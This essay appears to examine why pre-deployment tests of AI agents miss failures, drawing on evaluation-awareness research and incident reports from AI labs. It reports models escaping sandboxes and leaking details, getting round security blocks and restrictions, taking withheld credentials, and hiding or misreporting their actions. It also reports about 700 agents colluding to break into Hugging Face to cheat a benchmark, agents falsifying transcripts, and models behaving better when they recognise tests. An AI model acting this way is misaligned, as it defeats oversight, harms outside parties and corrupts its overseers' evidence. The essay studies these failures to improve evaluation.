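Testing each step of a job separately also can't show how often the whole job will succeed, because that depends on whether the steps fail on the same cases. If a job has ten steps and each works 90% of the time, multiplying the success rates gives 35% for the whole job. The true figure could be 90% if every step fails on the same invoices, or zero if each step fails on a different tenth of them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which proposes a way to certify an agent's reliability without assuming that failures are independent, rejects simple multiplication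 as unsafe. It also notes that a lower bound on reliability that assumes nothing about how failures are related is often exactly zero. The firm can avoid most of this problem by testing whole jobs, from the first email to the payment.

Under the same proposal, a certificate covers only the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of components in the test. For invoices, the mix matters a great deal because the number of forgeries can change. Suppose ten of the 1,000 test invoices were forgeries and the agent caught them all. By the exact formula, its failure rate on forgeries could still be as high as 26%. If forgeries stay equally common, the firm will receive 100 in a year and could pay 26 of them. If fraudsters learn that an agent now pays the invoices and send 500, the firm could pay 130. Fraudsters will also repeat whatever works, so new forgeries may soon stop resembling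 those in the test.

Testing the agent on 300 forgeries would be much better than adding more ordinary invoices. If it caught all 300, the upper limit on the share of forgeries it misses would fall to 1%, or one successful forgery in a year with 100 attempts. The firm can only run such tests for dangers it knows about and can imitate.

### Two agents with the same test results

More trials cannot show how an agent handles a situation that never occurs in the tests. For example, a careful agent and a gullible one may both match every invoice to a purchase order and hold payments to a new bank account until the firm's staff confirm it. The gullible agent makes one exception: if it asks a supplier about the new account and receives a plausible excuse, it pays without confirmation.

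| Situation | In the tests? | Careful agent | Gullible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | Yes | Pays | Pays |
| Invoice without a purchase order | Yes | Holds | Holds |
| New bank account | Yes | Holds and asks | Holds and asks |
| Supplier answers with an excuse | No | Still holds | Pays |

The firm is replaying old emails, which contain no answers to the agent's questions, so the two agents produce identical records no matter how many invoices the firm replays.

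Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, turns this into a general argument. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. If some sequences of events can occur in deployment but not in the tests, then for any safe policy there is a second policy that copies it everywhere the tests can reach and fails everywhere else. Both policies give the same distribution of test records, so no analysis of those records can show which one the firm has. If the tests do reach the dangerous events, but only with probability ε in each run, the number of runs needed to detect the problem grows in proportion to 1/ε, much as in the rule of three.

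Liu concludes that good test behaviour certifies an agent for deployment only with a "bridge assumption" that connects the tested situations to the real ones. A firm can support this assumption by extending the tests, for example by having staff answer the agent's questions as suppliers would. It can also restrict the system so that the agent's behaviour can vary less, for example with software that passes on only the invoice's fields and never a supplier's free text. Or it can use trustworthy evidence other than behaviour, such as an inspection of the model's internal workings. A firm that does none of these and still deploys the agent is assuming that the agent will treat suppliers' answers much as it treats their other emails. The tests are not evidence for that assumption, though it may well be true.

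Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an estimate can be in such cases when the evaluator sees only what the model does (a "black-box" evaluation). Suppose that excuses arrive with 1% of real invoices but almost never in tests, and that the gullible agent loses $6,000 each time. The firm's annual loss is either nothing or $600,000, depending on which agent it has. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two agents, any estimate from randomly sampled tests will be off by at least $125,000 on average (5/24 of the difference between the two losses). An evaluator who chooses each test based on earlier results can do better against some triggers, but for well-hidden ones the minimum average error is still $37,500 (1/16 of the difference).

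### Predicting choices in a changed setting

Perhaps an observer could predict the agent's behaviour better by working out what it wants and believes. A clerk who has always phoned suppliers about new accounts presumably thinks fraud is a danger, and will probably phone about a suspicious refund too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well such reasoning can work for an AI agent.

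The analysis rests on two assumptions about the agent. The first is that it acts as if it had a world model, meaning a set of beliefs about what causes what, and chooses whatever it expects to give the best result. The second is that it is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the setting where people have observed it. When the setting changes, the agent is "weakly predictable" if an observer can rule out at least one decision in the new setting, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one.

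The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Observers know exactly how well each works in ordinary patients. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a value that 40% of them would have had anyway. The existing data show that treatment A helps all of those 40% and treatment B helps half. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what either treatment does once the drug has changed their blood pressure, so two world models that fit all the existing data can still disagree completely about these patients.

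| | Helped among the 40% | Helped among the 60%, after the drug | Helped overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model 1, treatment A | All | Two-thirds | 80% |
| World model 1, treatment B | Half | None | 20% |
| World model 2, treatment A | All | None | 40% |
| World model 2, treatment B | Half | All | 80% |

An AI with the first world model would choose A, and one with the second would choose B. Both have behaved identically so far, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

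The limits on what the AI might believe follow from simple arithmetic. Among the 40%, treatment A leads by half, which contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to its overall advantage. The unknown 60% could add or subtract up to 0.6. The AI may therefore believe that A's advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8. In a simple case like this, where q is the share of past cases that already matched the new setting and g is the advantage of the better decision in those cases, the observer can rule out the worse decision only if:

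> q × g > 1 − q

If 80% of patients already had that blood pressure, the known part would be 0.4 and the unknown part at most 0.2, so the observer could be sure the AI would choose A.

The invoice firm plans a large shift of this kind. A person reviews everything the agent does in the tests, but at work the agent will release payments unsupervised. If almost none of the tests resemble unsupervised work, q is close to zero and the agent's past conduct rules out almost nothing. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the agent in several different settings can narrow the range, so the firm's tests should vary the things that will change at work, such as whether a reviewer is present and whether suppliers answer. They also prove that if the agent knows something will change but nobody can specify how, its past behaviour cannot rule out any decision.

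These results already rest on assumptions that favour the observer. A real agent may have slightly wrong beliefs, which widens the range in the medical example from [−0.4, +0.8] to [−0.55, +0.88]. It may also pursue something that only resembles its assigned goal, such as clearing the inbox instead of paying the right people. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, past behaviour provides no information about what the agent will choose in the new setting.

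### From answers to actions

Many safety tests require an even larger leap, because they describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, without ever letting it act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such tests depend on two assumptions. One is that a model's answers match its behaviour inside a "scaffold", the software that feeds an agent information and carries out its commands. The other is that its behaviour in some situations carries over to the rest. Both are bridge assumptions in Liu's terms.

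The paper's example of how the assumption about scaffolds may fail is an AI company about to replace its model. A questionnaire would state plainly that the model will be retired tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. An agent working there would instead receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip about a rival's product and one cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to notice that the upgrade meant its replacement. It would also have far more options than "yes" and "no", and each action would change what it saw next.

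Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open, but their argument is strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who relies on a questionnaire. The argument applies less to the invoice firm's simulation, in which the agent reads real emails and uses imitation tools, but that simulation still depends on the assumption about situations.

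### Tests that the model recognises

A test can contain the right situation and still mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than it would at work. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The simplest way to look for it is to count remarks such as "this looks like a test" in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

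Anthropic therefore examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations, the large sets of numbers a model produces as it processes text. It used a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions, and found signs that the model was considering the possibility of a test without saying so in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. In one transcript, a simulated user of an illegal online market tried to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused and discussed the danger of nuclear proliferation, while the tool's descriptions included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

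The percentage depends heavily on what is counted. Signs of awareness appeared in only 7.6% of the model's individual turns, with another 9.4% ambiguous, but in more than half of the full investigations, each of which can include several conversations. Some investigations ended with a discussion of the test itself, which probably inflates the figure for investigations. Anthropic also applied the tool to about 2,700 turns from its staff's ordinary coding work and found signs of awareness in seven, or about 0.3%. So the tool does not find awareness everywhere, although ordinary coding also contains fewer dramatic situations that might set it off.

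A rough calculation shows how much recognition could distort a result. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and normally otherwise:

> measured failure rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × true failure rate

If the model recognises 29% of tests, the true rate is 1.4 times the measured one, which is no worse than many other errors in this kind of work. If it recognises 99%, roughly the share of conventional tests that GPT-5.2 identified in OpenAI's study, the true rate is 100 times the measured one. An average can also hide higher rates of recognition in the scenarios where an assessor most needs an accurate result. Anthropic found especially high rates of unspoken awareness in scenarios about shutdown, about agents with a lot of freedom in high-stakes work, and about agents that discover wrongdoing.

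Sometimes the distortion is bad enough for evaluators to discard a result. Anthropic said it withheld full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it recognised the test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment for the same reason.

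A model that recognizes a test can also look more capable than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model worked out which web-research test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### Can anyone measure unspoken awareness?

A model's unprompted remarks about being tested are becoming a less informative sign of whether it can recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's figures for two successive Claude models. When AISI's researchers asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Between the two models, the share of interactions in which the model raised the subject of testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An assessor who looked only at unprompted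 remarks would have concluded that awareness of testing was disappearing.

Reading a model's activations should show whether it has recognised a test, but these readings are hard to check because nobody knows for certain what the model recognised. Donnelly and colleagues got round this by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then applied three families of tools for reading activations, without giving the tools the symbol's meaning, and compared the readings with the symbol. None of the tools reliably detected when the model had recognised a test.

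One of those families, activation oracles, is related to the tool Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, which is a reason to treat the 29% as a rough indication that could be too high or too low. The experiment does not show that Anthropic's tool fails, since the models and the details of the methods differ. Donnelly and colleagues' model also mainly recognised exam questions. When a prompt reminded it of its training, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on a standard multiple-choice exam but to only 0.2% in a set of scenarios about misbehaving agents. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about recognising exams than about recognising a fake office.

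Unreliable tools for reading a model's internal state also weaken one way around the theoretical limits. Srivastava shows that an evaluator who can read that state does not face the same limits, but the number of samples needed grows with 1/γ². γ is the tool's accuracy when the hidden state is present plus its accuracy when it is absent, minus one. A tool that is right 95% of the time in both cases has a γ of 0.9. If it is right only 55% of the time, γ is 0.1 and the evaluator needs 81 times as many samples. If it is no better than a coin toss, γ is zero and no number of samples is enough.

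Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is more common than the company believes.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. Researchers can check this by suppressing the awareness and seeing whether behaviour changes. Anthropic recorded the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview on pairs of prompts that differed in whether an agent recognised a test. It took the difference between the activations as the internal pattern for awareness, then subtracted that pattern while the model took the behavioural tests, a technique called steering. It did the same with two related patterns, one for sensitivity to monitoring and one for behaving differently when unobserved.

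The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Most of the increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did normally. As a control, Anthropic subtracted random patterns of similar strength. These had smaller or insignificant effects, so the disturbance alone probably does not explain the increase.

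This is moderately good news about Mythos Preview. Awareness of being tested improved its results a little, but the model did not behave completely differently when that awareness was reduced. However, subtracting a pattern may remove only part of the awareness, in which case the true effect would be larger.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes other studies that disagree about the size of the effect. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that inserting or removing a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of open models. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety test, and Schoen and colleagues found that they made models take fewer covert actions. These results may be compatible, because the models and tasks differ. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak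 links in open models between detecting a test, acting on that knowledge and responding to attempts to control it, but it examined the effect on behaviour closely in only one model.

Newer models may change their behavior more when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell from 57% to 53%. On a different task, which was not designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in the scoring. The drop in cheating is large enough to take seriously, but peralice did the work in a couple of days and describes it as very tentative, and the added sentence may simply have acted as a hint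 to behave well.

Anthropic's own measurements support this. As cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company now scores transcripts by whether internal signs of evaluation awareness are connected to a concrete choice the model makes. The share that met this standard was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 29% for Mythos Preview comes from a different measure, so it does not form a trend with the 43%. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is justified, since an assessor needs to know both to correct a test result.

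The invoice firm cannot read its model's activations, but it can copy peralice's comparison by running the same difficult invoices with and without a sentence announcing a test. If the agent makes fewer wrong payments with the sentence, the firm should assume that its other test results are too favourable. If nothing changes, the agent may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

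A prompt's wording can also change a test result, even when the model does not recognise that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites AISI research in which scores for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was a question.

### Are real models as unpredictable as the theory allows?

Liu's gullible agent was deliberately built to match the careful one in every test, and ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such an exact match by accident. A model that rejects false excuses in the emails it has seen will probably reject many in new emails too. Real models also show regularities that the theorems do not assume. A conflict of goals shifted most models' behaviour in the same direction across AISI's 11 workplaces, and OpenAI's simulations correctly predicted the direction of most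 large changes in ChatGPT's misbehaviour. The theorems rule out guarantees, but an assessor may still be able to make a useful forecast.

This answer is good for honest mistakes in familiar work but weaker for fraud. A fraudster searches for the one excuse that works, so the relevant case is the worst one. Srivastava also points out that the theorems apply to ordinary models too. The same gap arises whenever users put a system into conditions that the tests barely sampled, as happens in most new deployments.

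Regularities can help a firm estimate the rate of a rare failure if they link it to something more common. Suppose the agent skips the check on a new bank account once in every 100 invoices, and one skipped check in 100 leads to a wrong payment. Multiplying the two rates gives one wrong payment in every 10,000 invoices. A test of 1,000 invoices would probably include no wrong payments, but it should include about ten skipped checks, which the firm can use to estimate the first rate. The estimate holds only if skipped checks keep leading to wrong payments at the same rate.

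Assessors can also measure how well they understand the patterns in a model's behaviour. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes giving a developer the results of one set of tests and asking it to predict the results of another set without running them. A developer that does little better than chance probably can't predict how its model will behave in the real world either. The invoice firm could run its agent on ordinary invoices, write down how it expects the agent to handle refunds, foreign currencies and merged suppliers, and then test the agent on those cases.

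Chan acknowledges that it may be simpler to run more tests and skip the predictions. For the invoice firm, the predictions seem worth the small effort, because a surprise would reveal a mistaken assumption as well as a failure. But if the agent recognises every case in both sets as a test, the firm could predict every result correctly and still be wrong about what the agent will do with real money.

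## What did AI companies' checks before internal use catch and miss?

AI companies usually use a new model internally before they sell it. Staff use it as an agent to write code, run experiments and help train other models, often with access that no customer would give it. This internal deployment is a useful test of the methods described so far, because the company judges the agent's risk before giving it access and then sees what it does.

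### Anthropic's 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview

Until early 2026, Anthropic let its staff use a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could go straight into coding tools in which software, instead of a person, approves many of the agent's actions. While training Claude Mythos Preview, the company saw such a large jump in capability that it worried the model might damage its internal systems. For the first time, it kept a new model out of these tools for 24 hours and gave access only to a small group of testers.

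Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) used the time to run about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. According to Anthropic, these included:

- a larger version of its automated behavioural audit, in which another AI model puts the new one in invented situations
- the same kind of audit with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed
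- tests of its ability to evade safeguards
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous capabilities
- measurements of how much reasoning it could do without writing any of it down
- a replay of a week of real prompts from the staff's coding agents, with monitoring software reviewing the results
- a review of its recent behaviour in training
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal the company's main cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model

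The testers found no evidence that the model consistently pursued harmful goals of its own. It refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and once it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it.

The team also found some causes for concern. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It could do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make any scheming harder to spot. It sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. The team still recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and Anthropic opened the model to wide internal use on February 24, 2026.

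### What monitored use revealed

By the time Anthropic published its account on April 7, it had observed a few dozen significant incidents. The most serious ones all involved early versions of the model:

- During a test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a sandbox and contact the researcher in charge. It did so, then published details of its method on several public websites, which nobody had requested. The researcher found out from an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park.
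- A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation. It stopped all similar evaluations, including those of other staff, despite warnings to be careful.
- It put internal technical material on a public website against the wishes of the employee it was working for.
- It obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from it.
- In a few cases it hid what it had done. Once, after getting an exact answer by a forbidden method, it reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate.

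Software that reviewed records of the model's internal use provided upper limits on how often several kinds of misconduct occurred.

| Conduct | Reported frequency |
|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction to finish a task | Less than 0.01% of completions |
| Starting another agent with wider permissions than the user probably intended | Less than 0.01% of completions |
| Clear dishonesty, such as planting flaws in software and reporting them as discoveries | Less than 0.0002% of completions |
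| Putting confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open | Less than 0.0002% of completions |
| Trying to manipulate an AI model that was judging its work | Fewer than ten cases |

A completion is a single response from the model, so a long task can include many. Attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the agent lacked access it needed or when something had broken, which supports the earlier suspicion about obstacles.

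Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times in response. It considers the final version greatly improved and found no clear case of dishonesty or a cover-up in it, though the model still takes reckless shortcuts in lower-stakes work.

The main conclusion of the 24-hour check has held up fairly well. Anthropic is fairly confident that the incidents were attempts to finish an assigned task by unacceptable means, not signs of a hidden goal. But the company had introduced the check to gain assurance that the model would not cause damage inside its systems, and on that question the result was falsely reassuring. An agent that is trying to help can still cause researchers to lose their evaluations.

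### Why the check missed these incidents

Anthropic gives three reasons:

- The AI model that runs the automated audit finds it hard to fake very long sessions. Many of the worst behaviours are also rare, so testers need a large number of such sessions to see one.
- Restricting access to a few testers kept the company safe but reduced the variety of situations. The whole staff would later use the model in many more ways.
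- The 24-hour limit encouraged testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

Rarity alone would have been a serious obstacle for testers. By the rule of three, they would need about 1.5 million completions for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in 0.0002% of them, or once in 500,000. A busy company can produce that many in ordinary use, but producing and reviewing them in a day would be difficult.

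The replay of a week's prompts from real work may not have solved the problem of variety, because staff had written the prompts for earlier models, and people probably give a weaker model easier jobs and less access.

During training, the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, using the same method as in the later sandbox incident. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar conduct before the model's internal release, but could not tell whether the model would behave that way in real work. Its testers therefore needed more tests and a way to interpret the signs they already had.

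Anthropic still considers the check worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models. It plans to rehearse the assessments on an earlier version of the model, so that technical problems don't use up the 24 hours, and to run more of them inside the tools that staff use. The second change seems more important because, unlike a rehearsal, it could add situations that the tests leave out.

### How a safer model can pose more risk

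Each version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used seemed safer than Claude Opus 4.6 on every test that isolated its propensities. Yet Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

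A more capable agent can do more damage when it acts badly. It often chooses methods that its user finds hard to follow, so casual supervision is more likely to miss its mistakes. Because it is usually reliable, people also give it more powerful tools and watch it less closely. In the earlier formula, the chance of an attempt falls, but the chance of success and the harm both rise.

The invoice firm could make the same trade without noticing. Its first agent attempted five wrong payments a year, the firm's checks stopped four of them, and the fifth cost $6,000. Suppose a new model makes half as many attempts. The firm is pleased, raises the payment limit and checks less carefully. A wrong payment now costs $20,000, and the checks stop only two attempts in five:

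> 2.5 attempts × 0.6 that succeed × $20,000 = $30,000 a year

The new model is twice as safe per invoice, but the expected loss is five times as high. No one could have predicted this from a propensity test, because the increase comes from the firm's own decisions. If the firm kept the old limit and checks, the new model would halve the expected loss to $3,000.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's existing tests also missed failures in a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff saw the failures during limited, monitored use. OpenAI had announced in May 2026 that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

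In one case, staff asked the model to improve its result on a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its findings only on the company's internal messaging system. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to post on a public website, and spent an hour finding a way around the sandbox restrictions that blocked it. Earlier models had given up when they reached these restrictions.

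A test that ended after 50 minutes would therefore have recorded the agent staying inside its sandbox. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries credited it. The disclosure did little obvious harm, but nobody could have reversed it if the information had been sensitive.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When security software blocked it, it found a workaround and openly explained that the workaround was meant to get past the block. OpenAI concluded that a monitor which approves or blocks one action at a time is not enough, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve.

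OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents, and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in real use.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which its models had been doing less well.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.
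- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, and it failed only because it timed out. That rating seems too low, since the outcome depended partly on luck.

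The replay is good evidence that the safeguards work against problems like the ones OpenAI had already seen. It is weaker evidence about new problems, because the designers had learned from the same incidents. Several weeks of renewed use without a serious circumvention is more reassuring, provided the monitor would have detected one.

The invoice firm can easily adopt two of these ideas. It can run a test for as long as the real job takes, for example by leaving the agent overnight with a payment that the simulated bank keeps rejecting. It can also add every real mistake to its fixed set of difficult cases.

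### The Hugging Face intrusion

Anthropic and OpenAI both found problems after deliberately giving a model access to internal systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unintended access during tests designed to decide what safeguards they would need.

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether an agent can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. The agents found ways out, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform researchers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part.

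According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained access to some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private test data to a public page and took control of a customer's application on another cloud platform. Inside OpenAI, they gained full administrative control of a group of research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

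OpenAI invited outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

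Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the benchmark. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from this group. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers dishonestly, but believed the scoring system would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. In METR's view, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. On either account, they were trying to cheat on a test.

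The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined it, though a few refused and some tried to stop others from releasing private data. Testing one agent alone could not have shown how a large group would behave once its members began assigning work and encouraging one another.

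Some agents also falsified the test's own records. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) that an agent had misrepresented which command it had run or what result it had received. All the cases it found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. METR says it could have missed subtler cases. Such falsification is a serious problem for assessors, who normally treat the transcript as a reliable record of what the agent did.

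METR's findings have other limits. The team relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the enormous transcripts. It could not run the main model itself, and OpenAI could remove confidential material. Some removals were unmarked, although METR says that none of those affected its conclusions. The agreed scope did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, so the evidence on those questions comes mainly from OpenAI.

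### Warnings and missing safeguards

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The people who later lead the incident response do not learn how significant this is |
| June 27 | A security tool detects unusual activity, and staff trace it to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advise that the test does not need to stop |
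| July 4–7 | Agents overload a shared software service, and staff find that someone has gained control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline, repairs it and resumes testing |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not detect the intrusion |
| July 19–21 | An alert leads staff to the agents | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, informs Hugging Face and discloses its role |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The company largely accepts this and says it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Staff already had evidence of dangerous behaviour and let the tests continue, so better tests would not have fixed the problem.

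The agents also lacked many of the protections that customers' agents have. Evaluators often remove safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities. OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks, and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The tested agents were therefore more dangerous than the ones customers would use.

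OpenAI was monitoring most of its staff's coding agents at the time, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The system it had in July might not have done as well.

### Other tests that leaked

Irregular, a company that tests models' cybersecurity skills for AI developers, had a simpler failure. One of its tests asked a model to play an assistant to a malicious employee and get into a fictional company's database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff had not noticed that the fictional company's name matched a real internet domain, and that the test environment had internet access by mistake. In a few runs, models attacked the real organisation, extracted credentials and reached a production database.

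Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular argues that the incidents reveal little about any particular model, because the real site was poorly protected and the models treated it as part of the exercise. Irregular has an obvious interest in blaming configuration, which is easier to fix, but its explanation is plausible because several developers' models were involved.

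The incidents were hard to find because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The agent is also supposed to behave like an attacker in these tests, so software that looks for suspicious activity will raise alarms throughout. Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations. It now plans to check fictional names before every run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time.

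The AISI tests described earlier had a similar result, although OpenAI notes that the instructions in those tests identified which networks the agents could attack. AISI started the tests on July 25 and told OpenAI about the problem nine days later, on August 3.

These cases make it hard to separate testing from access, because an agent has real access whenever its actions can affect real systems, even if its operators call the exercise a test. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another during training in May, before the July tests began. In Irregular's test, a real organisation was within reach even though the developers thought they were running a simulation.

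The invoice firm should therefore inspect its sandbox as carefully as the final system. It should:

- confirm that the test login does not work on the real bank page
- make sure that emails to the pretend suppliers cannot leave the building
- check that no invented supplier shares a name, domain or account number with a real one
- monitor the test and decide beforehand who can stop it

If the test environment were connected to the real account by mistake, and the firm had removed the daily limit to see what the agent would do, the whole $3 million would be at risk before the firm had officially deployed the agent.

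### Did later checks improve?

OpenAI made its checks much stricter for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff could use the model as a coding agent. Software monitors all of the model's tool use inside the company, including during tests and training, and alerts people who can stop it. OpenAI paused any work that did not yet meet these rules.

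The company also built new tests, including one based directly on the Hugging Face incident. That test gives the agent extremely hard ExploitGym tasks and places another system nearby that it could attack to get the answer. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first three rows, both models use their highest reasoning setting.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
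| Retried or got round an action that an automatic reviewer had refused | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the nearby system to cheat on a hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Received a serious misconduct flag in simulated office work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The last row comes from a deployment simulation that used 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI's staff. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be chance. In one case, a user asked Astra to find the cause of duplicate notifications, and Astra took a service's secret credential and used it to read messages without asking permission. Less serious flags were far more common, at 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol.

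This is a better forecast than Anthropic had for Mythos Preview, because it covers thousands of real tasks and gives a number that can be checked against later monitoring. But like OpenAI's earlier simulation of coding agents, it replaced only the final turn, so it could miss harm that builds up over a long task. In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra's advantage remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, which is somewhat reassuring.

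Outside testers were less able to rule out harmful behavior. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more clearly ruled this out, it did so in 2 of 500. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often suspected this, so AISI does not know how Astra would have behaved with real ones.

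OpenAI's own test of similar conduct had found no attacks, but it used different targets in a different environment. OpenAI accepts that the result is limited evidence about other tasks.

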